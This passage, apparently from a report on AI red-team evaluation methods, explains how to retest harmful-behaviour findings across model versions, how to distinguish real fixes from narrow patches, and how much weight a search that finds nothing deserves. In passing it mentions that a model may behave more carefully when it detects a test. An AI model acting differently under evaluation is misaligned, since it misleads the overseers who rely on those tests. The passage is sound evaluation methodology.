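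That left 12 failures and an overall reproduction rate of 89%. The first round had reproduced 57 of the 108, or 53%. The higher figure includes some replications that had more chances to succeed, so it doesn't measure how current models behave. Wang and colleagues caution that a failed replication doesn't show a report is false. For seven of the 12 failures, the report described the harmful command but little of what led up to it.

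Their later audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows how a change in test conditions can look like a fix to the model. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the replications, and a setup error removed 15 more. In the other 63, the model caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. Counting the 30 blocked replications as safe would have made the improvement look larger, even though they didn't show what the model itself would do.

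### Testing both versions together

To find out why a replay failed, the tester has to run the old version again alongside the new one:

1. Send the original prompts to both versions and draw new samples, with the same settings and judge.
2. Send both versions new paraphrases, written without looking at how either version responds.
3. Run a new search on both versions with the same attacker, budget and number of seeds, and retest whatever it finds on new samples.

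Each explanation predicts a different pattern of success rates:

| Explanation | Original prompts, old version | Original prompts, new version | Paraphrases, new version | New search, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False original finding | Low | Low | Low | Could go either way |
| Changed settings or judge | Low, but high under the original conditions | Low | Low | Could go either way |
| Real fix | High | Low | Low | Finds little of the same kind |
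| Narrow patch | High | Low | High | Finds more of the same kind |

Too few trials can produce any of these patterns, so the tester needs a confidence interval for each rate. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 20% one for a single prompt, with 80% power, takes about 80 responses from each version. With 20 from each, the test would detect the difference less than a third of the time. To claim that the weakness exists in both versions, the tester needs evidence from each one.

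Testers also need to run the paraphrases on the old version, because rewording can weaken an attack on any model. Suppose the original prompts succeed 60% of the time on the old version and 5% on the new one, and the paraphrases succeed 10% of the time on the new version. If the paraphrases succeed 50% of the time on the old version, the fix covers much more than the exact wording of the original prompts. If they succeed only 12% of the time there, they were too weak to test the fix.

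The new search reveals patches that cover simple rewordings but miss, for example, a different persona or language. If researchers search only the new version, a better attacker can make it look worse, as may have happened with Fable 5.1. Searching the old version again guards against this and, because its weakness is already known, shows how often the search finds a weakness that is really there.

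### The weight of a null result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how much a search that finds nothing should count. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the search reports the weakness in a model that has it, and $q_0$ the probability that it reports the weakness in a model that doesn't. A null result multiplies the odds that the model is free of the weakness by

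$$\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

Kaur writes the inverse ratio, giving the odds that the model has the weakness. If the search detects 90% of real cases and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the factor is $0.95/0.10 = 9.5$. If it detects half of real cases, the factor is $0.95/0.50 = 1.9$. Starting from even odds, the probability that the weakness is still there falls to about 10% with the better search and 34% with the worse one.

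A high success rate on weak models isn't enough by itself to make a failed search good evidence that a model is acceptable. One of Kaur's examples is a search that reports harm for 90% of unsafe models but also for 85% of acceptable ones. This search is only $0.15/0.10 = 1.5$ times as likely to find nothing on an acceptable model as on an unsafe one.

To estimate $q_1$, the tester needs a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the problem. For a retest, the old version is the obvious choice, once new samples have confirmed that it has the weakness. The older models in ROGUE-AI also served as positive controls, since they showed that the harm was reachable.

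The estimate of $q_1$ is uncertain. If nine out of ten searches find the weakness in the old version, the 95% confidence interval for $q_1$ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, a null result on the new version gives a factor of only about 2. Estimating $q_0$ requires a model without the weakness, which may be harder to find, but an upper limit on $q_0$ is enough for a cautious answer.

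The factors from independent null results multiply. Suppose an evaluator starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's rule, the combined factor must then be at least 100. That takes three searches with a factor of 9.5 each (two give only about 90) or eight with a factor of 1.9 each.

Each trial has to be a complete search that starts again with a new seed or operator and shares no results with the others. A hundred prompts from one adaptive search count as one trial, because each prompt is based on the last response. Counting them as a hundred trials would make a null result look far stronger than it is.

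Success on the old version can also overstate how well the search would work on the new one. The new version may have a milder form of the same weakness, which is harder to find, or it may behave more carefully when it detects a test. A null result is therefore evidence mainly against a weakness about as strong as the old version's.

### When the old version is no longer available

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model such as Gemma can keep testing it, but a company can withdraw a commercial model. Nobody can then take new samples to check whether the original finding was sound or whether the paraphrases would have worked on the old version. The tester also loses the most relevant positive control. If the attacker model has improved in the meantime, the tester can't separate the effect of that improvement from a change in the target. For Fable 5.1, testing Fable 5 once more with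 the newer attacker would have separated the two.

Saved responses from the old version allow some comparisons with the new one. AI4I kept every judge's vote, so it could recalculate its results under five voting rules. With the full responses, a tester can also apply a new judge or a new definition of success to both versions. But saved responses can't show how the old version would have reacted to a new paraphrase or a new search.

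While the old version is still running, the tester can therefore collect many responses to the confirmed prompts, their paraphrases and a set of prompts that no search selected. The two versions' rates on the unselected prompts can be compared without the bias in replay. Running several complete searches would also give an estimate of $q_1$ that can be used later if the attacker, budget and judge stay the same. If none of this data exists, an older open-weight model can serve as a substitute control, but the search may detect the weakness more or less often on that model than it would have on the missing version. The tester can still measure how often the new version fails, but has no sound basis for saying whether it has improved.
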